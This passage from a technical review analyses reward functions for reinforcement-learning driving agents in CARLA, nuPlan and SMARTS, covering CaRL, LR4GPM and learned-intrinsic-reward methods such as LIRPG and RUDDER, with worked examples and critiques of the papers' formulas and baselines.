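- A forecast of a collision within one second: 0.5.
- Comfort: 1 minus one-twelfth for each of six limits on acceleration, jerk and turning that the car exceeds.

If the car covers 0.1% of the route in a step while driving 4 km/h over the limit and on course for a collision, it earns 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025. The episode ends if the car collides, leaves the road, runs a red light or stop sign, strays more than 30 metres from the route or stands still for more than 90 seconds. The terminal penalty T is 1 for collisions and red lights and 0 in the other cases. Jaeger and colleagues keep T small so that a novice agent doesn't lose reward by starting to drive.

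Roach's reward terms measure how closely the car matches the speed, position and orientation that hand-written rules prescribe, so the agent gets the most reward by copying the rules even where they are poor. For example, the rules prescribe lane changes at fixed points, and an episode ends if the car strays 3.5 metres from the prescribed lane. The car therefore has to change lanes at those points regardless of traffic, which often leads to collisions.

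Jaeger and colleagues trained agents on both rewards with PPO at two mini-batch sizes. The mini-batch is the number of recorded steps over which PPO averages each update. Large mini-batches make updates less noisy and allow many simulators to run in parallel. The table gives the mean driving score and the standard deviation across five training runs:

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
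|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| Route completion | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

Roach's detailed feedback helps with small mini-batches, but with large ones the agents got stuck on not driving at all on many routes. Standing still satisfies the position and orientation terms but earns little for speed. By the end of training, the agents had begun to accelerate but had not learned to steer. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that the less noisy updates from large mini-batches make it harder to escape such a local optimum. Unlike the stopped car on the ramp, these agents were not exploiting their reward, because driving well would have earned more.

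The best results for the two rewards are 34 and 38. This difference is smaller than the spread between Roach's runs, so the simpler reward is not clearly better at this amount of training. Its advantage is that it works with large mini-batches. The two rewards also differ in both their formula and the conditions that end an episode, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adding terms instead of multiplying them.

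Waiting at green lights, by contrast, does exploit a real loophole in Roach's reward. Suppose a light is red for 30 seconds and green for 5. A car that never moves earns the full speed reward 86% of the time with no risk of a collision. A car that drives on can earn it nearly all the time, but only until it crashes. Waiting is therefore better for a car that still crashes often, which may explain why many agents stopped waiting as they improved. Under the route-completion reward, waiting earns nothing, and the total cannot exceed 100.

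Jaeger and colleagues used their reward to train an agent, CaRL, for 300 million steps. It reached a driving score of 64 on a benchmark of 36 routes. A version trained for 10 million steps with a smaller mini-batch scored 31. The original Roach method scored 22, but much of its 42-point gap with CaRL comes from differences other than the reward. Replacing Roach's training settings with ones from Atari games raised its score from 22 to 33, and using the mean of its action distribution instead of the most likely action raised it to 34. CaRL also had 30 times as much data and a wider view of the road. Jaeger and colleagues report no run of Roach's reward at the larger scale.

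A rule-based planner, PDM-Lite, still scored higher, at 73. It receives information that the other planners lack, including which type of hazard is coming, and has special rules for some hazard types. It also drives more slowly, averaging 12.5 km/h against CaRL's 16.4. CaRL's two main failures were missing motorway exits and being too slow to get out of the way of cars that ran red lights.

### Does the reward have the same optimum as the driving score?

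A flawless drive earns both the maximum reward and the maximum driving score, as Jaeger and colleagues intended, but a drive that earns the maximum reward is not always flawless. CARLA also penalises driving too slowly, failing to yield to an emergency vehicle and taking too long over a scenario, and the reward has no term for any of these. Without discounting, a very slow drive can therefore earn the full reward but not the full driving score.

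Jaeger and colleagues rely on the discount factor to make the car drive fast, but discounting also reduces the value of future progress. The agent takes ten steps a second with γ = 0.99, so on a 1 km training route at CaRL's average speed, all its future progress is worth only about 4.6 points. An early collision therefore reduces the agent's return by about 5.6 points, including the terminal penalty, although the agent loses nearly the whole route. A car that drives at 8 metres per second and crashes after 90% of the route gets twice the discounted return of one that finishes cleanly at 4 metres per second.

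Even without discounting, the two measures treat imperfect drives differently. An infraction scales down the entire driving score, while under the reward a major infraction leaves earlier progress untouched and forfeits everything after it. The table compares six drives on a 1 km route, using the penalties from version 2.0 of the driving score:

| Drive | Total reward | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
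| Hits a vehicle after 10% of the route, then finishes | 9 | 60 |
| Hits a vehicle after 90%, then finishes | 89 | 60 |
| Hits a vehicle after 90% and two more before finishing | 89 | 21.6 |
| Drives cleanly but stalls halfway | 50 | 50 |
| Has one near miss early on, otherwise perfect | 88.6 | 100 |
| Runs a red light after 95%, then finishes | 94 | 70 |

In the first two rows, the early and late collisions lower the driving score by the same amount, but the early one lowers the reward by 91 points and the late one by 11. The second and third rows have the same reward because training stops at the first collision, so the agent never learns to avoid a second one.

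A near miss is different because some soft penalties reduce the reward for later progress. In CARLA, the penalties for a forecast collision and for discomfort last 500 steps, or 50 seconds. At CaRL's average speed, the car covers about 23% of the route in that time and loses half the reward for it, even though near misses don't affect the driving score.

Of the 13 pairs of drives in the table that neither measure scores as a tie, the two measures rank six in opposite order. The examples are deliberately awkward, so this is not an estimate of how often the measures disagree on real drives. CaRL hit other vehicles about one-seventh as often as Roach did, which suggests that a reward with these faults can still train a fairly good driver. Jaeger and colleagues did not test the exact alternative, a telescoping reward that equals the change in the running driving score and lets the car continue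 after an infraction.

### The same reward on nuPlan

Jaeger and colleagues also tested their method on nuPlan, a simulator that replays 15-second scenes from recorded traffic. nuPlan's closed-loop score resembles the PDM score, which several newer driving models train on directly, but its weighted average also includes speed-limit compliance.

Here the route-completion reward had an obvious fault. A car that finished its route before the 15 seconds were up had nothing left to gain, so it had no reason to avoid a crash afterwards. Agents drove aggressively for quick progress. Jaeger and colleagues therefore added a survival bonus:

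new reward = 0.4 × old reward + 60/N

where N = 150 is the number of steps. A perfect drive still earns 100 in total, but 60 of those points now come from lasting until the end.

The bonus also changes the result of Knox and colleagues' check. In CARLA, a crash halfway along the route earns 49 and a parked car earns 0. On nuPlan, the same crash halfway through the scene earns 0.4 × 49 + 30 = 49.6, while a parked car that nothing hits earns 60. Parking now ranks above crashing, as it should, but the tolerance for risk is still high. Driving has a higher return than parking if more than about 21% of drives succeed and the rest crash halfway.

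With the bonus, CaRL scored 91.3 when other road users followed their recorded paths and 90.6 when other vehicles reacted to the car. These were the highest scores in the comparison among planners that relied on learning alone. A rule-based planner scored higher, at 92.8 and 92.1.

Jaeger and colleagues then trained a version whose reward follows the nuPlan score more closely. The new reward adds terms for progress, time to collision, speeding and discomfort, weighted 5:5:4:2 as in the score, whereas the earlier one multiplied progress by penalties for the other three. This version scored 93.9 and 93.1, ahead of the rule-based planner in both kinds of traffic. It also trained for 1 billion steps instead of 500 million, so the new reward may account for only part of the gain.

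The same additive reward worked badly in CARLA, where agents settled on not driving because a stationary car satisfies the speed, comfort and collision terms. On nuPlan, the car starts each scene at the human driver's speed and may be hit if it stops, which helps PPO avoid learning to stay still. A reward that resembles the score more closely can therefore help in one simulator but fail to train the agent in another.

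## LR4GPM: learning a reward and its combining function from the score

Writing the additive reward that worked on nuPlan required knowledge of both the score and the simulator. LR4GPM (Learning Rewards for Global Performance Metric) uses an algorithm to learn the reward instead. Qian and colleagues assume that the engineer has a score but no reward. Their algorithm fits a reward to the score, trains the agent on that reward for a while, and then refits the reward using drives from the improved agent.

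The aim is to maximise

ρ(E[ν(η)])

where, as before, ν measures each drive and ρ combines the averages. ν can be any function of the whole drive, even a yes-or-no verdict on whether it succeeded. Qian and colleagues assume that ρ is known and differentiable. But the algorithm never differentiates ρ itself. It only has to calculate the score of any set of recorded drives, so a weaker assumption would probably do.

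### Fitting rewards to sets of drives

A neural network outputs a vector reward for each state and action. Adding these rewards up over a drive, with discounting, gives a vector return R(η). A polynomial ρ̂ then turns the average returns of a set of drives into a predicted score. The algorithm trains the network and the polynomial together to minimise

loss = (1/n) · Σₖ [ρ(mean of ν over Bₖ) − ρ̂(mean of R over Bₖ)]²

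where B₁, …, Bₙ are sets of drives from a replay buffer, a store of past drives.

Suppose the score is again the simplified A × (1 − b), where A is the share of clean drives and b is the average time as a share of the maximum. The buffer holds a clean drive that took 70% of the maximum time, a crash after 10% and a clean drive that took 50%. The three possible pairs score 0.30, 0.40 and 0.35. Two learned rewards would fit all three scores exactly if one added up to 1 for a clean finish, the other added up to the time share, and the polynomial x − x·y combined them. The same drives can form many different sets, each with an exact score, so the algorithm gets many training examples from a small amount of driving.

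The network may learn rewards other than these two. If it doubled the reward for a clean finish and the polynomial halved its coefficients, the predictions would be the same. The learned rewards therefore need not correspond to safety, time or anything else an engineer could name.

The number of drives in a set also affects what the algorithm learns. In the coin-flip example, choosing at random between the slow and the fast road scores 0.36, against 0.27 for either road alone. A set of n such drives scores 0.36 − 0.09/n on average, because the safer drives are also the slower ones. With one drive per set, the average is 0.27, so the data don't show the benefit of mixing. Qian and colleagues used 20 drives per set in their driving test. With sets of that size, the average in the coin-flip example is 0.3555.

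Although ρ is known, Qian and colleagues learn ρ̂ instead of applying ρ directly to the learned returns. Those returns only approximate the true quantities, and ρ̂ can make up for some of the error. The per-step rewards are useful for training because they let the agent learn a value function and can give it feedback long before a drive ends.

### What a function of averages cannot express

Qian and colleagues say their framework also covers trajectory-level scores. For example, setting ρ to the identity and ν to CARLA's driving score gives the mean driving score. But the fitted model is always a function of average returns, which limits what it can represent.

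In the two-leg route, a collision on the first leg multiplies the score by 0.6, and giving up at the halfway point halves it. For cars without memory, the two events are independent. If x is the probability of a clean first leg and y the probability of finishing, the mean score is

(0.6 + 0.4x) × (50 + 50y)

Two learned rewards and a quadratic polynomial can match this exactly, which no single per-step reward can do. However, LR4GPM can fail to distinguish between cars with memory. A car that finishes only after a clean first leg averages 65 and one that finishes only after a collision averages 55, but LR4GPM predicts the same score for both if the state leaves out the collision. Adding more rewards doesn't fix this, because the state has to record the collision, which the telescoping reward also requires.

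### Why the two phases alternate

The fit is reliable only for drives like those in the buffer. Suppose the current policy in the network-control test has a throughput of 10, and the logarithm of throughput is approximated by the quadratic polynomial that best matches the curve at that point. Raising throughput to 12 increases the logarithm by 0.182, and the polynomial gives 0.180. Tripling throughput to 30 increases the logarithm by 1.10, but the polynomial gives no increase.

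The reward network has the same problem, but it is harder to notice. An agent that trains for long on a fixed reward reaches states that were rare in the buffer, where the network's outputs may be wrong. The agent can then collect high learned rewards without improving its score. New drives with the updated policy reveal where the predictions fail.

Qian and colleagues therefore finish neither phase before starting the other. A perfect fit around a poor policy would be wasted effort, and so would the best possible policy for a poor fit. One round of the algorithm goes as follows:

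1. Draw sets of drives from the buffer, calculate their scores and update the reward network and the polynomial.
2. Train the policy with PPO on the learned rewards for a fixed number of steps.
3. Make several candidate policies and keep the one with the best true score.
4. Add new drives from that policy to the buffer.

The buffer starts with drives from a policy that chooses its actions at random.

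### The extended PPO and its advantage formula

PPO changes the probability of each action according to its advantage, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than the policy's average behaviour in that state. If the advantage is positive, the action becomes more likely. PPO also limits this change to keep each update small. In the driving test the limit was 0.4, so raising a good action's probability by more than 40% in one round of updates brought no further gain.

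To judge actions, PPO also trains a critic, a network that predicts the return from each state. In LR4GPM, the critic's prediction V(s) is a vector with one entry for each learned reward. Qian and colleagues print the advantage as

Â(sₜ, aₜ) = ρ̂( (1/|E|) · Σ_η Σₖ γ^(k−t) · rₖ(η) ) − ρ̂(V(sₜ))

where E is the current batch of drives, |E| is their number, rₖ(η) is the learned vector reward at step k of drive η, and the inner sum runs from step t to the end of the drive.

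The average over η includes every drive in the batch, so at a given step t it is the same for all of them, whatever action each car took. The other term, ρ̂(V(sₜ)), depends only on the state. The formula therefore barely distinguishes a good action from a bad one.

Suppose two drives reach the same state at the same step, where the critic predicts a return of 5. One car brakes and then collects a return of 10, while the other accelerates and collects 0. With a single reward and ρ̂ left out, ordinary PPO gives braking an advantage of 5 and accelerating −5. The printed formula averages the two returns first, so both actions get 5 − 5 = 0. Each drive's own return is still part of the average, so some of the correct signal remains. With 20 drives in a batch and a roughly linear combining function, that signal is about a twentieth of its usual strength.

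The code probably computed something other than the printed formula. The paper's table of settings lists a value of λ between 0.8 and 0.99 for every test, but λ does not appear in the formula. It is a parameter of generalised advantage estimation, a standard technique that blends the rewards from an individual drive with the critic's predictions along the way. Qian and colleagues promised to release their code after publication, but there seems to be no public copy of it and no corrected version of the paper.

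Two repairs suggest themselves. One is to drop the average and put each drive's own return through ρ̂. The other is to calculate an ordinary advantage for each learned reward and add these up, weighted by the gradient of ρ̂, as in the method of Bai, Agarwal and Aggarwal. The repairs have different aims, which the coin-flip example brings out. Suppose the car currently takes the slow road on 80% of drives, so that A = 0.78, b = 0.58 and the score is 0.328, and suppose the learned model matches the score exactly. The average advantages at the start of the drive are then:

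| Calculation | Slow road | Fast road |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the batch, as printed | 0 | 0 |
| Each drive's own return through ρ̂ | −0.058 | −0.058 |
| Separate advantages, weighted by the gradient | −0.043 | +0.173 |

Only the gradient weights push the car towards taking the fast road more often, which raises the score. When each drive's own return goes through ρ̂, both roads get equally bad values, so the updates cancel out on average. This repair in effect trains the agent on the trajectory-level version of the score, where mixing the two roads brings no benefit.

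It also ignores everything before step t. A car that has already used most of its time gets the same advantage for an action as one that has just started, even though a clean finish counts for less under the DAI formula when the drive is slow.

If the code used each drive's own return, the policy update did not optimize the average-based score. The averages would then affect the final policy only through the fit and the choice among candidate policies. The paper does not make clear which calculation produced its results.

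### Devices to stabilise training

The agent's reward keeps changing, and the reward network's training data change as the agent does. Qian and colleagues add four main techniques to deal with this.

**Target reward network.** The algorithm keeps an older copy of the reward network and refreshes it at regular intervals. In the pseudocode, the agent receives a weighted sum of the old and new rewards. If a new fit raises the reward for a certain action from 1 to 3, for instance, and both networks have equal weight, the agent receives 2. (Elsewhere the paper describes training on the older copy alone.)

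Each round ends with an **optimistic policy update**, in which the algorithm collects several separate batches of drives and makes one candidate policy from each. It runs every candidate, calculates its true score and keeps the best. The driving test used 16 candidates and the robot tests used 8.

Before each fit, the algorithm uses optimistic sampling, which means it draws more sets of drives than it needs and discards those with the lowest scores. In the driving test, it drew 84 sets and kept 64. This improves the fit around good driving, but the reward network trains on fewer of the failures it has to learn to penalize.

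**Reward diversity.** The learned rewards could all end up nearly the same, and a vector of identical rewards is no more expressive than a single one. LR4GPM therefore adds a term to the loss to encourage different rewards to have different returns. Qian and colleagues write this term as a positive multiple of the squared distances between returns. Minimising the loss would then make the returns more similar, so the code presumably subtracts the term. Even then, the network could increase the distances indefinitely by scaling up its rewards while the polynomial scaled down its coefficients. The paper mentions normalising the returns, which would prevent this, but does not make clear whether the squared-distance version used normalised returns.

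The reward network's learning rate must also be at least as high as the critic's, and the critic's at least as high as the policy's. In the driving test, the rates were 0.0051, 0.0003 and 0.0001, respectively. Changing the policy slowly gives the critic and the reward network time to adjust to its changes.

### Tests on robots and a computer network

For each test, Qian and colleagues tried various settings with 5 random seeds each, then reran the best settings with 20 new seeds. That is a lot for the field; Jaeger and colleagues used five when they compared driving rewards. The results appear only as learning curves, without a table of final scores, so readers can rank them but can't tell the exact size of any gain.

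| Test | Score | Compared with | Result for LR4GPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, Half-Cheetah, Walker2D | Discounted sum of the task's own rewards | PPO with those rewards at every step | Slightly worse, with the largest gap on Walker2D |
| Reacher | The same | The same | Better |
| Iroko | log(throughput) − log(delay) | PPO with a hand-written reward; separate learned rewards for throughput and delay | Better than both, but slower to converge |
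| SMARTS loop | DAI 2020 score | PPO with the winner's and runner-up's rewards; one learned reward; REINFORCE | Better than all four |

The first four tasks come from MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In three of them a simulated body has to move forward, and in Reacher a two-jointed arm has to bring its fingertip to a target. The scores are additive, so a per-step reward can express them, and one learned reward is enough. However, LR4GPM receives only the total, never the per-step rewards. After 1 million steps it performed nearly as well as an agent that received every reward. This suggests that recovering per-step rewards from totals can work well in practice, despite the large worst-case data requirements that Ren and Xie proved for offline learning.

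Qian and colleagues attribute the better result on Reacher to LR4GPM replacing a sparse reward with a denser one. But the appendix gives Reacher's original reward as minus the fingertip's distance from the target, minus a penalty for effort. That reward is already dense, since the agent gets useful feedback at every step, so something else must explain the result. One possible explanation is that LR4GPM chooses the best of 8 policies in every round, a step the paper does not describe for ordinary PPO.

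Iroko simulates a data centre in which a controller divides bandwidth among computers. Its default reward adds up each computer's share of the maximum bandwidth, then subtracts penalties for the squared length of queues and for uneven allocation. The score has no term for evenness, so Qian and colleagues trained the PPO agent on a somewhat different goal from the one they judged it on, which weakens the comparison. However, they tried several weights for the queue penalty and reported the best.

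The comparison with separate learned rewards is more informative. That method fits one reward to throughput and another to delay, the two quantities in the score, and it did about as well as PPO with the default reward. Throughput is bytes received divided by delivery time, which is a ratio of totals rather than a sum over steps. LR4GPM only has to match the final score, not throughput itself, which may be why it did better.

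### The 2020 driving competition

The DAI 2020 competition was one of the first large contests for planning and interaction in traffic. *NeurIPS 2022 Competition* (2022), a proposal for a later contest on the same simulator, names it and CARLA's 2019 challenge as the two earlier contests that targeted similar problems, and contrasts them with the many contests about detecting road users or predicting their movements.

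Teams had from 14 August to 14 October 2020 to train agents and submit them for automatic scoring. Besides the single-car track, the competition had one for groups of cars that had to merge, turn or cross together. *SMARTS* (2020), the paper that introduced the simulator of the same name, mentions three competitions with thousands of submissions in total.

The simulator's default reward is the distance travelled along the route, with optional penalties for collisions, leaving the road and similar faults. According to Qian and colleagues, agents trained on it scored poorly, and many participants worked hard to write a better one. Distance has a weight of 0.5 in the score. The other half depends on safety, time and lane position, which the default reward leaves out except for any penalties.

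Qian and colleagues trained PPO agents with the rewards that the winner and the runner-up wrote. Both agents did well on the loop-shaped course, but LR4GPM did better. This is the paper's most striking result, because people had designed those rewards specifically for this score.

Only the reward functions in this experiment came from the competition, so the result does not establish the paper's claim of beating the winning submissions. A submission also includes a choice of inputs, a network and a training procedure, which may have contributed to the winner's success. Qian and colleagues do not give the two reward functions, and their table of PPO settings omits the driving test, so readers cannot reproduce these baselines from the paper.

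According to DAI's call for participation, an academic committee would rank the winning teams by their leaderboard scores, the technical merits of their solutions and the quality of their presentations, so the gold-prize team may not have had the highest score. The best reward for one loop also may not have been the best across the competition's routes.

Hand-written rewards for the simulator remained hard to get right in later years. *Uni-RLHF* (2024), which collects human feedback for reinforcement learning, includes three driving scenarios from SMARTS, and its multi-part reward for them took a number of adjustments to develop. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) reports that when unsafe events had separate penalties, and the penalty for a collision was larger than the one for leaving the road, the car tended to drive off the road instead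 of learning to avoid collisions.

A reward learned from the score would not necessarily prevent this. If the score penalizes leaving the road less than the alternative, a reward that fits the score accurately will too.

### Why a single learned reward did worse

One baseline learned a single reward, rather than a vector of rewards, from the score. It did worse than LR4GPM, which Qian and colleagues attribute to the score's non-linearity. They present this result as empirical evidence against the reward hypothesis, the claim that maximising the expected sum of one reward can express any goal.

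The result agrees with the proofs, since the DAI score multiplies safety by speed. But the proofs apply to a fixed reward that has to rank every policy. A learned reward can change in every round, so it only has to lead to a better policy than the current one.

The DAI score is close to linear over small changes. Suppose the share of clean drives rises from 90% to 100% and the average time falls from 40% to 30% of the maximum. The term for safety and speed rises from 0.216 to 0.280, a gain of 0.064. A single reward whose weights come from the score's gradient at the starting point predicts a gain of 0.060, and an error of 0.004 hardly explains a clear defeat.

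The single reward may have performed worse for practical reasons instead. It has to fit drives from many earlier policies, and a straight line fits such a wide range less well than a polynomial in several rewards. It may also adapt too slowly as the policy changes. Qian and colleagues do not say whether this baseline had the same candidate selection and optimistic sampling as LR4GPM.

Setting the weight of the safety-and-speed term to zero would help separate these explanations, because the remaining score is linear in lane position and distance. If a single learned reward still performed worse than LR4GPM on the same course, non-linearity could not be the reason.

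The REINFORCE baseline also did poorly. REINFORCE is an older algorithm that adjusts the policy using the outcome of whole episodes. This version used the score directly, so its objective was correct. It failed because the score for a whole drive gives little information about which of the drive's many actions raised it.

Qian and colleagues also tried learning a separate discount factor for each time step, and learning the value of each action without a reward. Neither approximated a non-linear score well. Learning action values also requires a simulator that can restart from any state, because the score of an action is an average over many drives that begin with it.

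### How much of the gain comes from selecting policies

LR4GPM uses the true score both to fit its rewards and to pick the best of several candidate policies. Picking the best candidate would raise the score even if the learned rewards were useless.

Suppose random updates spread the true scores of 16 candidates in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the evaluations are accurate, the best candidate scores on average 0.018 higher than the typical one. Selecting the best candidate in each of ten rounds with the same spread would add about 0.18 to the score. Noise in real evaluations reduces the gain, but this selection is a simple evolutionary search and can be effective on its own.

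Choosing a policy this way also takes many drives. Qian and colleagues evaluate each policy on five sets of drives, both during training and in the final tests. With 20 drives per set and 16 candidates, that makes 1,600 drives in each round of the driving test. They do not state whether these drives count towards the training steps in their learning curves. If they do not, LR4GPM had far more experience than the curves show.

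The ablations, in which Qian and colleagues removed one device at a time in the driving test, give a partial answer:

| Device removed | Effect |
|---|---|
| Optimistic policy update | Little difference at first, then a growing gap |
| Optimistic sampling | Slower learning and a much lower score |
| Reward diversity | Significantly lower score and less stable training |
| Target reward network | Lower score and more variation between runs |

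The agent still learned without the choice among candidates, so that choice cannot explain the whole result. The same ablation is the best evidence that the code did not compute the advantage formula as printed. Under that formula, the policy would have had almost no information about individual actions, and without selection among candidates it should have improved very slowly.

The large effect of optimistic sampling is harder to interpret. It may come from a more accurate fit around good drives, as intended, but discarding the worst sets also changes which mistakes the reward network learns about. The paper does not measure the network's accuracy separately from the agent's score.

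Qian and colleagues compared four distance measures for reward diversity. Squared distance worked best, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, worked worst. They suggest that the divergence is a poor fit because it is asymmetric, while the learned rewards have no natural order.

No experiment tested the competition rewards with the same choice among 16 candidates. That comparison would show whether the learned reward is better than the winner's or LR4GPM won because its policies could be checked against the true score. Another missing baseline is a hand-written vector reward. The simulator records collisions, time, lane position and distance, and the formula that combines them is public. An engineer could give the agent these quantities and recalculate their weights from the formula's gradient after each update, without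 a reward network.

### Replication and later work

Nobody appears to have published a replication of LR4GPM as of December 2026, and the paper omits several details needed for one. It does not give the number of learned rewards in the network and driving tests, the degree of the polynomial, or the length of training in the driving test. For the MuJoCo tasks, the text describes sets of one drive, while the table of settings lists sets of five. The method has 20 settings to tune, compared with nine for the PPO baselines, and a replication would have to tune many of them again.

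The evidence on driving comes from one course with one set of weights. A reward network trained on a single loop may have learned facts about that loop, such as where cars tend to crash, instead of rules that carry over to other roads. *Getting SMARTER for Motion Planning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) introduces a broader test suite from the simulator's developers, which includes turns at intersections and a task in which the car follows a leading vehicle without knowing its intentions. Each scenario has varied traffic and road layouts, so the suite could test whether a learned reward transfers.

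*Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* presents GERS, a method meant to improve performance in environments that the agent has never seen. GERS learns additional shaping rewards from scores in separate validation environments. Like LR4GPM, it needs only an overall score as feedback, but it does not learn a function that combines several rewards.

The telescoping reward of Nägele and colleagues has made part of LR4GPM's task unnecessary for trajectory-level scores. An engineer who can calculate a running score during the drive gets an exact reward without fitting anything. LR4GPM may still be useful where the score depends on averages over many drives, or where the running quantities are unavailable and only the results of whole drives are known. The score in its own driving test depends on averages over many drives, although the simulator also supplies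 the separate quantities.

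## Experiments with other learned rewards

LR4GPM learns several rewards and a function that combines them, while most other methods learn a single reward per step. The impossibility proofs show that a single per-step reward cannot express some scores, but it may still help an agent find one good policy.

### Choosing a reward by what the agent learns from it

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, define the optimal reward problem. They take an agent with a fixed learning algorithm, a range of environments that it may face, and a fitness function F that gives a number to the agent's whole history. F can have any form, so it could be a driving score. The optimal reward is the r that maximises

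E[F(history of the agent when it learns from r)]

This nests one optimisation inside another. In the inner loop, the agent learns to collect as much of r as it can. In the outer loop, a search procedure adjusts r and checks how F changes. The reward r need not resemble the fitness function F.

In their main experiment, a simulated animal lives for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by 1 for every step on which it is not hungry. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty animal cannot eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards, each of which assigns a number to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best was:

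| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The difference of 0.04 in the top row is a small penalty for thirst. Every reward that beat the best reward that ignored thirst had such a penalty, and only a narrow range of penalty sizes worked well. If the reward made water too attractive, the animal drank too much and ate too little.

The fitness in this experiment is a sum over steps, so a reward of 1 for every step without hunger expresses it exactly. Animals with that reward did very poorly. Singh and colleagues suggest that these animals explored too little. Because the animals' initial estimates are near zero, small negative rewards would encourage exploration by making familiar actions look worse than untried ones. A reward can therefore express a score exactly and still be a bad one to learn from.

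Testing each of the 3,240 rewards for one lifetime takes 243 million steps, even though each reward has only four numbers. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) replaces this exhaustive search with gradient ascent. Its agent has a model of its environment, plans a fixed number of steps ahead and favours the actions with the highest planned value. A small change in the reward changes the planned values, which change the action probabilities, which change the true objective. The algorithm multiplies these rates of change and uses the result to adjust the reward during the agent's life.

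They tested it on a simulated bird that looks for worms at the ends of three corridors. The worm is never more than six steps away, so a bird that planned six steps ahead gained nothing from an adapted reward, while birds that planned fewer steps ahead gained a lot. When the reward could be adjusted separately for every situation and action, birds of every planning depth approached the best possible result. This held even when the birds' model left out the walls between the corridors, though learning then took more than ten times as long. The learned reward makes up for what the agent cannot foresee. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, by the same three researchers, makes this claim in general.

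### Passing a gradient through the policy update

Most current agents do not plan with a model. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, extended the idea to agents that learn by adjusting a policy network. Their algorithm, LIRPG, adds a learned "intrinsic" reward to the task's own reward. Let θ be the policy's parameters, η the parameters of the learned reward, and J the expected return from the task's own reward. Each round has two updates:

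1. The policy takes a step of size α towards a higher sum of both rewards, which changes θ to θ′.
2. The learned reward takes a step towards a higher J, the true objective, at the new policy θ′.

The learned reward does not appear in J, but it influenced the step from θ to θ′. By the chain rule,

rate of change of J with η = (rate of change of J with θ′) × (rate of change of θ′ with η)

Suppose a car either brakes or accelerates, and braking earns a true reward of 1. The probability of braking is 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is 0.5 at θ = 0. With α = 1 and a learned reward of η for braking, the policy update gives θ′ = 0.25·(1 + η), so θ′ increases with η at a rate of 0.25. When η = 0, θ′ is 0.25, and the probability of braking increases with θ′ at a rate of 0.246. The product of the two rates is about 0.06, so raising η by 0.1 raises the true return after the update by about 0.006. The algorithm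 therefore increases the learned reward for braking.

The second update strictly needs new episodes from the updated policy. To save data, Zheng and colleagues reuse the old episodes and correct for the change in action probabilities.

Agents with the learned reward beat agents with only the game score on all 15 Atari games, and on nine of them by more than ten percentage points of human-normalised score. This comparison favours LIRPG, because Zheng and colleagues tried up to 24 combinations of settings per game and reported the best. If 24 settings were equally good, the best result would still be, on average, about two standard errors above a typical one through luck alone.

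Their robot tests are fairer, since they used the same settings for every robot. The task's reward came as a lump sum every 20 steps. LIRPG improved on PPO for four of the five simulated robots and did worse on the fifth, a four-legged "ant". In a further test, the policy trained on the learned reward alone, without receiving the task's reward directly. Compared with training on both rewards, it did about as well on three robots, better on one and worse on one, so the learned reward had evidently captured much of what the task required.

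All these tests used an ordinary discounted sum as the true objective. In principle, the outer update could use a non-linear score instead, because it needs only an estimate of how the score changes with the policy. For a score given at the end of a drive, the simplest estimate is the one REINFORCE uses, but REINFORCE did poorly on Qian and colleagues' driving test. LIRPG also applies the chain rule through only one policy update, so it ignores effects of the learned reward that take many updates to appear.

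LIRPG outputs a scalar per-step reward, and the grid experiment also uses scalar per-step rewards, so the impossibility proofs apply to any fixed version of these rewards. But a suitable reward still exists for any single deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, and an outer search can look for that reward by trial and error without knowing the policy in advance. The search cannot succeed if the best policy needs information missing from the agent's state.

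Sorg and colleagues partly avoid this limit because their rewards can depend on the agent's history, such as how long ago the bird last visited a place. Their agent also picks actions at random, giving higher probabilities to those with higher planned values. If the slow and fast roads in the coin-flip example have equal planned values, the agent takes each half the time and scores 0.36. An exact maximiser has no reason to prefer this result.

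### Spreading one score over many steps

*RUDDER* (2018) introduced an influential form of return decomposition, which fits per-step rewards to whole-episode scores. It trains an LSTM, a neural network with a memory for sequences, to predict the episode's final score at every step. Each step's reward is the change in that prediction. If the car runs a red light and the predicted score drops from 80 to 56, the reward is −24.

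These changes in prediction telescope like changes in a running score, so their sum is the last prediction minus the first. Because the network has a memory of the episode, the reward for a step can depend on earlier steps. This matters on the two-leg route, where finishing is worth more after a clean first leg.

With equal numbers of the four outcomes, a perfect predictor starts at 60, the average score. It moves to 75 after a clean first leg and to 45 after a collision. Finishing then brings +25 in the first case and +15 in the second, and giving up brings −25 and −15. The table compares the resulting totals with those of two methods that give each state-action pair a fixed reward:

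| Outcome | True score | RUDDER, with the starting 60 added | Regression on a sum | Uniform redistribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, finishes | 100 | 100 | 95 | 77.5 |
| Collision, finishes | 60 | 60 | 65 | 62.5 |
| Clean, gives up | 50 | 50 | 55 | 57.5 |
| Collision, gives up | 30 | 30 | 25 | 42.5 |

Uniform redistribution gives each state-action pair the average score of the episodes that contain it, divided here by the number of steps. It is easy to compute, but a harmless action gets credit for any good driving that tends to accompany it. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* uses one setting, K, to move between this method and regression. K is the number of steps from which the reward network reconstructs the score. When K = 1 and all episodes are equally long, the optimal rewards are those of uniform redistribution. When K equals the length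 of the episode, the method is ordinary regression. With K = 64 and episodes of 1,000 steps, the penalty for uneven rewards is about 1.5% as heavy as with K = 1.

The experiments used simulated robots that had to move forward for up to 1,000 steps and received one number at the end. Over 30 runs per method, the randomised version generally learned faster than RUDDER, uniform redistribution and LIRPG, and ended with better policies. It also beat plain regression on most robots, so the penalty for uneven rewards helped. According to the paper, RUDDER's weakness is that predicting a distant score is hard and requires recent data from the current policy.

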